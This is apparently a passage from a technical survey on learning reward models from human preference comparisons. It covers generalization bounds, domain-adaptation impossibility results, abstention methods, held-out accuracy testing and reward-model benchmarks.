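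Pukdee and colleagues used 16 synthetic items to test what happens when labelers don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They added small preference cycles to Bradley-Terry data in a way that left the best-fitting score unchanged, then trained on 128 to 131,072 comparisons. The typical error in the score fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original data and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered data. The average error in preference probability fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data.

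They also point out that the formula holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, for example when one model writes all the winners and another all the losers. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second. Editing a bad response into a good one breaks this independence, so a developer who builds pairs that way has less reason to trust that the formula fits. Even where the formula holds, a score learned from two models' outputs describes the difference between the models, which may not match what people prefer.

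The last assumption is that the developer later uses the reward model on the same distribution that the labeled comparisons came from. More data from that distribution cannot turn the bound into a guarantee for each individual input.

### Margin and connectivity

How much the bound says about another set of pairs depends on how the two sets are related. Pukdee and colleagues measure this by the connectivity degree. In its general form it is

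$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{R}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]},$$

where $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to the two responses in a pair. Connectivity is low if two functions in the class can agree on nearly all training pairs and still disagree on many test pairs. When the class contains $r^\ast$, the squared error on test pairs is at most the squared error on training pairs divided by $\lambda$.

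In the three-response example, the squared error of differences was 0.002 for pairs drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If A, B and C were drawn equally often for the test pairs, 44% of the pairs would contain exactly one C, and the squared error would be 0.44. For a class that can give each response any score, $\lambda$ is therefore at most 0.0045. Labelers almost never compared C with anything, so the data hardly constrain its score.

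Getting the order right is easier than getting the sizes right. If the error in a reward difference is smaller than the true difference, called the margin, the learned order is correct. For any $k>0$, the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly is then at least

$$\Pr\big(|\Delta r^\ast|\ge k\big)-\frac{\text{squared error on test pairs}}{k^2}.$$

If the squared error is 0.033, as in the table, and 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, then the model orders at least 77% of pairs correctly. Larger margins raise this guaranteed share, but the larger reward range that allows them also increases $\kappa$. A developer who only needs the order can therefore need far fewer comparisons than the reward bound suggests.

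Pukdee and colleagues tested both quantities on their synthetic items. Spacing the true scores evenly, while keeping their order and nearly the same range, raised accuracy, mostly when data were scarce. They then varied which responses served as losers. Connectivity was about 4 when the losers were a broad mix, 0.03 when they were nearly always the worst responses and 0.006 when they were nearly always the best. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. One would expect this from a worst case over the whole class, because the true reward may not be among the functions that are hard to learn. Choosing losers to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

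In a test on real preference data from the same paper, the researchers trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different data set. Each model was a linear score on fixed text representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had relabeled.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
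|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

The proposed explanation is that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP has smaller margins than the two safety datasets, but it connects better to the test pairs and outperforms them. UltraFeedback ranks first because it combines fairly high connectivity with the largest margins.

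Four data sets are few for testing a theory with two explanatory quantities, and some of the results fit it poorly. PKU-SafeRLHF has lower connectivity and a smaller margin than HH-RLHF, yet its accuracy is no worse. The margins were also calculated from the learned rewards, whereas the theorem concerns the true rewards. Connectivity would be exactly 1 if the training and test pairs had the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's own training data had a connectivity of 0.0009, below SHP's. With thousands of features and only 10,000 pairs, these estimates probably reflect sampling noise as well as real differences in coverage. The accuracy figures are better evidence. With the same amount of data and the same kind of model, changing the source of the comparisons changed accuracy by 8 points.

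### From a finite class to a neural network

A network with real-valued weights can represent infinitely many functions, so $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is infinite. Zhan and colleagues replace $|\mathcal{R}|$ with a bracketing number, which counts how many narrow bands are needed to enclose every preference function in the class. For a linear score on $d$ features, the logarithm of the bracketing number grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and so does the number of comparisons needed.

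For a large network, a bound based on counting the functions in the class requires an impractically large number of comparisons. A billion weights of 16 bits each make $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ about 11 billion. A developer would then need more than 2 trillion comparisons to guarantee a typical error of 10 percentage points in preference probability, even before accounting for $\kappa$. A richer class can also lower the connectivity but never raise it, because the worst case is taken over more pairs of functions.

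Other measures of complexity don't automatically solve this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, bound how often a neural reward model ranks a pair against the labeler's choice. Their model passes each prompt and response through random hidden variables, and the bound is the training error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{D+\ln(1/\delta)+\tfrac52\ln N+8}{2N-1}}.$$

$D$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of those hidden variables and a fixed starting distribution, summed over all $N$ comparisons. If each comparison contributes 0.5 on average, the added term never falls below 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip. The paper describes the bound as tight for large samples, but the average contribution must also be small.

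The counting bound is too loose to be informative even for the linear scores in the four-data-set test. Each has 4,096 weights, so at 16 bits per weight $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is about 45,000. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound on the squared error in preference probability is about 9, but that error can't exceed 1. The learned margins of around 10 would also put $\kappa$ above 20,000. Yet the best of these models ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly. The lemma shows why more data, a smaller class and a narrower range of rewards help, but a developer needs held-out comparisons to get an actual accuracy figure.

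## Why supervised learning cannot promise accuracy everywhere

All the bounds so far apply to error averaged over the labeling distribution. In Remark 4.2, Song and colleagues call an in-distribution guarantee "the best one could hope for from a supervised learning algorithm". The remark concerns the supposed equivalence of DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward, which needs pointwise accuracy, not just accuracy on average. In the three-response example, the mistaken score for C adds little to the mean squared error, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it leads to a policy that returns C about half the time. With the correct score, the policy would almost never return C.

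Song and colleagues state the remark without proof. A short argument proves most of it, but the claim as worded is too broad.

### Two rewards that fit the same data

Let $S$ be a set of responses to a single prompt, with total probability $p$ under the labeling distribution. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be two candidates for the true reward that are equal outside $S$, with $r_1 = r_0 + \Delta$ inside $S$.

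A developer draws $n$ independent responses for labelers to compare. With probability $(1-p)^n$, none of them falls in $S$. In that case the labelers read only responses on which $r_0$ and $r_1$ agree, so they choose in the same way whichever of the two is true. The records have the same distribution under both, and so does any reward model that an algorithm fits to them. But for a response $y$ in $S$, every possible score satisfies

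$$|\hat r(y)-r_0(y)|+|\hat r(y)-r_1(y)|\ \ge\ \Delta,$$

so the score is off by at least $\Delta/2$ under one of the two. Averaged over the draw of the records, the expected error at $y$ is at least $(1-p)^n\,\Delta/2$ for one of the two rewards. This holds for every algorithm, including randomized ones and networks of any size. The free zero point of comparison data doesn't change the result, since the same argument applies to the gap between $y$ and a fixed response outside $S$.

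The average error hardly registers the problem. An error of $\Delta/2$ on all of $S$ adds only $p\Delta^2/4$ to the mean squared error.

In the three-response example, let $S$ contain only C, and suppose C's true reward is either 0 or 1. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses and misses C with probability $0.999^{2000}$, or about 13.5%. If it does, the developer has no evidence about whether C is the worst response or the best. The example's reward model scores C at 1, which would be exactly right if C's true reward is 1. A cautious score of 0.5 would be wrong by 0.5 in either case and would add 0.00025 to the mean squared error.

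Even when C appears in a comparison, one or two labels reveal little about its reward. Labelers prefer A to C 62% of the time if C's reward is 0 and 38% of the time if it is 1. Distinguishing these two possibilities with 95% reliability takes roughly 40 comparisons that involve C. Only about two in every 1,000 comparisons do, so the developer needs around 20,000 in total to learn the reward of this one response.

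More data makes the unseen set rarer but does not eliminate it. With $n$ training examples, a set of probability $1/n$ has about a 37% chance of going unseen, however large $n$ is. Language models can also produce many rare responses, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows about $10^{235}$ different texts of 50 tokens.

The argument is related to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no algorithm learns well on every possible problem. In a standard version, there are $2n$ equally likely inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and the algorithm sees $n$ labeled examples, so at least half of the inputs remain unseen. If every labeling is possible, any guess on an unseen input is wrong under half of the labelings. The average error over all labelings is therefore at least 1/4, so some labeling gives at least that much error.

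Here even the average error over the training distribution is large, so an in-distribution guarantee also requires assumptions. The maximum-likelihood bound avoided this result by assuming a limited reward class. If the class contained every way of giving $K$ responses one of two scores, $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ would be $K\log 2$, and the bound would be uninformative until there were more comparisons than responses. A pointwise guarantee requires the tighter restriction that no two functions in the class agree on the common responses but differ much on the rare ones.

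### Samples from the new policy

The argument above leaves out that developers usually know what the new policy produces, because they can sample from it as often as they like. Only the labels are expensive. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Transfer Learning* (2010) is a recorded talk on whether unlabeled samples of this kind can reduce the error on a new task, and which notions of similarity between tasks give useful error bounds.

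Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, answered much of this for classification. Their algorithm receives labeled examples from a source distribution and unlabeled examples from a target distribution, and has to classify inputs from the target. They considered three assumptions:

- Covariate shift, meaning that both distributions share one labeling rule.
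- Closeness of the two input distributions, as measured on the sets where two classifiers in the class can disagree.
- A classifier in the class that has low error on both distributions.

They proved that covariate shift and only one of the other two conditions are not enough. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labeling rule makes its error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

One construction uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source distribution covers the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target covers the even-numbered points. The classifiers are thresholds, which give one label to the left of a cutoff and the other to the right. Any interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so the two distributions are close by the chosen measure. One rule labels the even points 1 and another labels them 0. Both rules fit all the data the algorithm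 receives, and any classifier's target errors under the two rules add up to 1. This is the two-function argument with the whole target distribution in place of the rare set. The result would be the same if the source gave the even points a very small probability.

If the source and target distributions are close and some classifier has low total error across both, a model with low source error will also have low target error. Its target error exceeds its source error by at most the distance between the distributions plus that classifier's total error. A developer can estimate the distance from unlabeled samples, but estimating the classifier's total error requires target labels, which the developer doesn't have.

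Ben-David and colleagues show that giving extra weight to the labeled examples that most resemble the new policy's responses can help greatly or do great harm, and the labeled data don't show which. In their example, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the target inputs lie in a short stretch at the right-hand end. The source labels are 1 except in a band just left of that stretch, where they are 0. The band is twice as wide as the stretch, so the best threshold for the source data labels both of them 0. Reweighting toward the target changes the label of the stretch to 1, which cuts the target error from 1 to 0 if the target labels are 1 but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are 0. Either case is possible even if the source and target share a labeling rule, because the two samples need not have any points in common.

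Another approach is to train features that look alike for both distributions. Zhao points out that making the inputs look similar cannot supply label information that the source lacks.

Good overlap between the source and target distributions is not enough by itself either. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a very simple rule fits the target perfectly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists the conditions under which this happens, including a source distribution that puts at least half as much probability on the relevant sets as the target does.

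A learner can fail on the target distribution even when the source overlaps it well. Suppose the source is uniform over a huge number of inputs, a random half of them labeled 1 and the rest 0, and the target is uniform over just one of those halves. Every target input then has the same label, but an algorithm can discover which label only if some input appears in both the labeled source sample and the unlabeled target sample. With $10^{235}$ possible texts, that practically never happens. The algorithm fails because the source labels are random and cannot be learned, so there is no in-distribution guarantee to carry over to the target. A developer who has such a guarantee as well as good overlap is in a much better position.

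### Shared features

According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), these hardness results mean that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assuming some structure or declining to act on some inputs. Song and colleagues illustrate the first approach in their Example 6.1, which is also a counterexample to a literal reading of their remark.

The example has one prompt and three responses, here called U, V and W. Each response has two numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The labeled data contain only U and V. The true weights are printed as 10 and 1, which would make W the worst response. But the example's conclusion that training should favor W requires weights of 1 and 10. The table uses those weights, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$.

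| Response | Features | True reward | In the labeled data | Probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | (1, 0) | 1 | yes | 0.01% |
| V | (½, ½) | 5.5 | yes | 1.1% |
| W | (0, 1) | 10 | no | 98.9% |

The features of V lie midway between those of U and W, so under any linear reward V's reward is midway too. If comparisons show that V beats U by 4.5, then W must beat V by 4.5. Any two linear rewards that agree on the gap between U and V therefore also agree on the gap between V and W, so the two-function argument does not apply here.

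The guarantee also holds approximately when the reward model has estimation error. If the model is off by $a$ on U and by $b$ on V, it is off by $2b-a$ on W. When U and V are equally common in the labeled data and the mean squared error on them is $\varepsilon$, the squared error on W is at most $10\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the score of W is accurate to within 0.1, although no labeler has seen W. As before, this assumes a fixed zero point.

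It also explains why DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both the winning and the losing responses in its training data. In the example, this is right because the best response is in neither group.

The guarantee depends on the labeled responses covering every feature that matters. If W has a third feature that U and V both lack, such as being written in another language, the labeled data do not constrain that feature's weight at all, and the two-function argument fully applies to W.

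Song and colleagues ran two synthetic experiments on this contrast. The first had 100 responses with 16 features each, and a true reward that was linear in those features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, whose features varied enough to determine all 16 weights. The best response was not among the 50, but both DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward raised its probability while lowering the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data.

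The second experiment used 500 responses, each with an independent random reward between −10 and 10, so one response's reward could not be inferred from another's. It again used 10,000 comparisons, drawn from half of the responses. DPO still moved probability to the responses outside the data, but now the data contained no information about which of them were good, so DPO could favor a poor one over the best.

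The researchers built a linear reward into the first experiment, so its success shows what happens when the reward is linear. Human preferences may not be linear in the features of a real language model, and nobody can check whether they are for unseen kinds of response without labels for them.

Assuming that a reward exists already imposes structure. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares two estimators on a list of $K$ responses, with the same number of labels for every pair. One estimates each pair's preference probability separately. The other assumes that each response has a single reward, so it can pool the $K-1$ comparisons that involve that response. The upper bound on the largest error over all pairs is about $\sqrt K$ times larger for the first estimator, or ten times larger for 100 responses. Both bounds hold for every pair because labelers compared every pair,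 which is feasible for a short fixed list of responses but not for free text.

### Permission to abstain

The alternative to structure is to let the model decline to answer. *Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, presents a framework for settings such as reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions affect which examples it meets. Inputs arrive one at a time, and for each the algorithm must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". It receives feedback when it abstains, and the aim is to limit how often that happens.

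With noise-free rewards, an algorithm that assumes linearity could abstain on U and V, and then score W correctly. Without shared features, it would have to abstain once for every response. Some simple classes cannot be learned this way. Suppose the inputs are numbers and the label is 1 inside some unknown interval. If every label so far has been 0, the interval could still be a tiny one containing the next number, so the algorithm has to abstain every time.

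*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) obtains a guarantee for such classes by giving the learner the unlabeled test inputs in advance. Its algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a classifier $h$ to the labeled examples. It then searches the class for a second function, like the one in the two-function argument, that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains on the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search until no such function remains.

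The guarantee has two parts. With high probability, at most $2\varepsilon^\ast$ of new inputs from the test distribution are both accepted and misclassified, and at most $\varepsilon^\ast$ of inputs from the training distribution are rejected, where

$$\varepsilon^\ast=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here there are $n$ labeled examples and $n$ unlabeled ones, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $n = 100{,}000$, $\varepsilon^\ast$ is about 10%, so up to 20% of the test inputs could be accepted and wrong. With ten million examples of each kind, $\varepsilon^\ast$ is 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes the required number of labeled examples grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, whereas without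 distribution shift it grows only with $1/\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors.

The only limit on the share of test inputs that the algorithm rejects is the share of training inputs it rejects plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set. In the three-response example, a reward model that refuses to score C can still score almost everything the reference policy writes, because that policy rarely produces C. For a policy that always returns C, the distance is 0.999, and the reward model might refuse to score anything that policy writes, though a developer would at least know that the scores were missing.

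Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why abstaining without unlabeled test data isn't enough. Anyone who finds one misclassified input can fill the test set with copies of it, and each copy looks ordinary on its own. In an experiment on handwritten letters, they repeated misclassified images many times in the test set. A simple version of their method rejected mostly these images. In a separate test, it rejected mostly capital letters, which were absent from training. Policy optimization can similarly concentrate inputs on a model's errors without an adversary.

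The theorem is hard to apply directly to preference data because it assumes noise-free labels. If the best function in the class has error $\eta$ on both distributions, no algorithm can in general bring the combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. When labelers split 73–27 on every pair, even a perfect reward model disagrees with 27% of the labels, and for $\eta = 0.27$, $\sqrt\eta$ is about 0.52.

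### Tests on unlabeled responses

A developer may prefer a single verdict on the new policy as a whole to a decision on every response. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes algorithms that give such a verdict. The algorithm examines labeled training data and unlabeled test data, then either rejects the test distribution or accepts it and outputs a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier must have low error on the test distribution. If the training and test input distributions are identical, it must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

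Fully checking whether two distributions match can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper's main algorithm checks only their moments up to some degree, meaning the averages of features, of products of two features, and so on. If these match, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two low-degree polynomials is also a low-degree polynomial, so its average is nearly the same under both distributions. The method needs low-degree polynomials that closely approximate the true classifier from above and below, which limits it to fairly simple classes of classifiers.

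The paper proves that efficient algorithms exist for halfspaces (which split the feature space with a flat boundary) and decision trees if the training inputs follow a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian for halfspaces. Other classes remain much harder to certify than to learn. Learning a convex region in $d$ dimensions under a Gaussian takes time exponential in roughly $\sqrt d$, but learning one with a certificate for shifted data takes time exponential in $d$.

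*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with no assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting a whole test set is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs. Without such assumptions, there is therefore probably no efficient algorithm of either kind, even for halfspaces. The researchers got around this obstacle for halfspaces by letting the algorithm choose inputs and get their labels before it sees the test set. For a reward model, developers would choose which responses labelers compare instead of using whatever the reference policy produces.

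A test that is required to accept only when the training and test distributions are identical has limited use after preference training, which always changes the policy. Researchers have therefore defined tolerant versions that must also accept small shifts. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for learning in one of these versions.

All of these guarantees contain a term that unlabeled data cannot remove, the joint error, which is the best classifier's error on the training inputs plus its error on the test inputs. The standard bound on test error was the sum of the lowest training error in the class, the joint error, and a measure of the difference between the input distributions. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) recently tightened this bound by removing the first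 term. If the best classifier is wrong on 10% of the training inputs and 10% of the test inputs, the joint error is 20%, and the bound falls from 30% to 20%, plus the measure of difference in both cases. But the joint error is unavoidable in the worst case, and a developer generally cannot estimate it without labels from the test distribution.

The settings also differ greatly from those of reward models. Texts don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and a reward model is a much more complicated function than a halfspace or a small decision tree.

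### Large pretrained models

In practice, reward models built on large language models often do well on responses unlike their training data. In the four-data-set test by Pukdee and colleagues, the model trained on SHP comparisons did nearly as well on UltraFeedback pairs as the one trained on UltraFeedback itself. Song and colleagues suggest that better generalization by the learned reward may be one reason online reinforcement learning performs better than their theory explains. Worst-case arguments allow for any true reward, and human preferences are surely more regular than that.

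Pretraining plausibly helps for the same reason that Example 6.1 works. A language model trained on a lot of text represents new and old responses with shared features, so a weight learned on one kind of response also applies to another. For a linear reward on fixed features, the connectivity degree measures how well the old comparisons cover the new ones, and computing it requires no new labels.

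However, results like those of Pukdee and colleagues are evidence about particular reward models on particular responses. The SHP model's accuracy is an average over a second distribution, so the model could still be wrong on that distribution's rare responses. The models trained on safety data did worse on the same pairs, so how well accuracy carries over depends on the training data as well as the pretrained network. The regularity of human preferences is also less reassuring once developers train a policy on the scores, because optimization makes the policy more likely to produce overrated responses.

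Remark 4.2 therefore holds when the learner has only independent comparisons and no assumption links rare responses to common ones. Under those conditions, no algorithm can guarantee an accurate score for every response, but an algorithm can guarantee a small average error over the labeling distribution if the reward class is limited enough to learn. A stronger guarantee requires either a further, stated assumption or a reward model that sometimes declines to give a score.

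## Testing the guarantee on held-out comparisons

A developer can measure a reward model's accuracy by testing it on comparisons from the labeling distribution that were held out from both training and model selection. Unlike the theoretical bounds, this test works for a network of any size and needs no assumption about the reward class.

### Accuracy and its interval

Developers should split the data by prompt. If pairs from one ranking end up in both the training set and the test set, the model can get test pairs right by memorizing the responses, and the measured accuracy is too high.

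Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the labeler chose. If the test contains $m$ independent comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy $\hat a$ is far from the true accuracy $a$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat a-a|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

For $m = 2{,}000$, the right side is 5% at $t = 0.03$, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a 95% interval of about 72% to 78%. Halving the interval takes four times as many comparisons. The normal approximation gives a narrower interval of ±1.9 points, but Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly for any sample size.

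The interval is too narrow if the comparisons aren't independent. If the 2,000 pairs came from rankings of nine responses, at 36 pairs each, there would be only about 56 rankings. Using 56 for $m$ is safer and widens the interval to ±18 points. Separately, if a developer picks the best of many models by test score, that model's score is probably inflated by luck. With 100 candidate models, the intervals must widen to ±4.6 points for all of them to hold at once with 95% probability. The developer can instead test the chosen model again on fresh comparisons.

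Testing for rare failures requires far larger samples. A failure with probability $p$ has probability $(1-p)^m$ of never occurring in $m$ independent trials, which is below 5% if $p$ is more than about $3/m$. So 2,000 trials without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.15%. To show that it is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure.

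Ordinary preference labels don't provide clean trials, because even a perfect reward model's predictions won't match all of them. In the three-response example, a test of 2,000 comparisons would pair C with another response about four times. The model wrongly ranks C higher every time, but labelers prefer A or B to C only 64% of the time. On average, the mistake therefore reduces the number of correct predictions by about one, which lowers accuracy by 0.06 percentage points.

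### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, while calibration depends on the predicted probabilities. When a calibrated model predicts a 73% chance that labelers will prefer the first response, they do so about 73% of the time. Developers check this by grouping test pairs with similar predictions and comparing each group's average prediction with how often labelers chose the first response, which takes only one label per pair. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is also calibrated if the order of the two responses is random, so good calibration doesn't show that a model is accurate.

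Two labels per pair allow a more direct test of the guarantee. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability that a labeler picks the first response, and $p^\ast$ the true one. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two independent labels, each equal to 1 if the labeler picks the first response and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-Z_1)(\hat p-Z_2)\big]=(\hat p-p^\ast)^2.$$

The two labels are independent, so their noise cancels and averaging the product over all test pairs estimates the mean squared error in preference probability, which the maximum-likelihood argument bounds. If the model predicts 90% and the true figure is 73%, the expected product is 0.029, the square of 0.17. With only one label per pair, a developer can't separate this error from disagreement among labelers. Turning the result into a bound on reward differences still requires a limited reward range and the factor $\kappa^2$.

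Labels that record how strongly labelers preferred a response can improve a reward model's calibration. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), models trained on such labels were better calibrated and made less confident predictions when the preference was slight.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Suppose a share $p$ of labelers prefers the more popular response in a pair. No model can match a randomly chosen labeler on that pair more than $p$ of the time, so the highest possible accuracy is the average of $p$ over all pairs. In the three-response example, a perfect reward model would match the labels on 55% of the comparisons between A and B.

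Agreement between labelers gives a range for this ceiling. Two random labelers agree on a pair with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of labelers who prefer the more popular response. The InstructGPT labelers agreed on 73% of comparisons. If they were split in the same proportion on every pair, $p$ and the ceiling would both be 84%. If instead they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the ceiling would be 73%. Any other pattern gives a ceiling between these two.

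The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4% of labels from familiar labelers. That is either close to the ceiling or almost 12 points below it. Accuracy against $r^\ast$ is equally uncertain. If the model orders a share $c$ of pairs correctly and $p$ is the same for every pair,

$$\text{accuracy against labels}=c\,p+(1-c)(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.84$, an accuracy of 72.4% means that the model correctly orders 83% of pairs. In the other case, it correctly orders about 99% of the pairs on which labelers have a preference. The same test score is compatible with both cases, and only repeated labels on the same pairs can help distinguish them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public data sets with such labels: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM.

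The ceiling can differ greatly between tests. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Each comparison has a single vote, and the best judge they tested, an ensemble of language models, matched 68.6% of the votes. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 69.2% of these votes but 91.6% of the labels on another benchmark, whose designers had checked which answers were right. Much of that gap probably comes from disagreement among voters.

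Clearer instructions can raise agreement among labelers. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three labelers judged each response, and clearer instructions raised the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%. This helps if the disagreements came from mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes mistakes from real differences in preference, such as when one user wants a detailed answer and another finds it too long. Instructions that settle those cases also change the target $r^\ast$. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. If most labelers prefer fluent wrong answers, a reward model can learn that preference and pass the test.

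### Benchmarks and other response sources

Public benchmarks don't test an in-distribution guarantee because their fixed prompts and responses, usually from many models, don't follow the developer's labeling distribution. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response, describes its queries as out-of-distribution.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts and responses from 20 models or human writers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect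 ones, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers labeled responses using methods such as running a program to check an instruction like "Answer without the letter u". These labels are less noisy than votes, but they measure correctness under the benchmark's rules, not the preferences of a group of labelers.

The best model in the RewardBench 2 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but 66.3% on precise instructions, where most of the leading models scored below 55%. Models averaged about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the correct response above three incorrect ones. If a model does this for each incorrect response 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it succeeds against all three only 73% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on RewardBench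 2, but 90.1% when Lai and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses from the same benchmark.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the text of the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. The changes included paraphrasing, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation and altering the layout of mathematical answers. The table gives the results for a reward model they trained in the standard way.

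| Part of RewardBench | Original accuracy | Average after changes | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Some of the changes are adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of correct code, so the drops from paraphrasing are a better guide to ordinary variation. The leading public models were also sensitive to the changes. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, correct answers always appear in a box and wrong ones under a heading. Swapping the layouts cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The classifier with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so the changes affect models' rankings as well as their scores.

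Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On hard chat, this cut the average drop in accuracy from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy on the original wording from 70.6% to 66.4%. The penalty also helped against changes it had not covered.

Developers can change the test comparisons to find out what a reward model is sensitive to. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on its held-out pairs, then on the same pairs paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish, and finally on mathematics and code. A drop in accuracy on the paraphrased or translated pairs points to dependence on wording, since the prompts and the content of the answers stay the same. According to a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning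 with Reward Models* (2025), accuracy in one experiment fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The survey also reports that the implicit reward models learned by DPO lost up to 7% in accuracy on responses from a different policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on response sources. The researchers trained five reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy they later wanted to improve and taking the rest from UltraFeedback. A public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and supplied every label, so labeler disagreement did not limit accuracy. The last column gives the variance of each model's scores on the policy's responses, after all the models' scores are adjusted to a common scale.

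| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

The model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback (76%) and the least accurate on the policy's own responses (59%). A developer who tested it only on its labeling distribution would overestimate its accuracy on the responses it is used to score, even before training had changed the policy.

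Good performance can also carry over to a new policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that its developers calibrated on answers from four other models, froze, and then used to train Qwen3-1.7B. Because the questions had known answers, they could check the judge's scores on all 25,600 responses from each run. Its predicted probabilities tracked true accuracy about twice as closely as those of a more conventional judge, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

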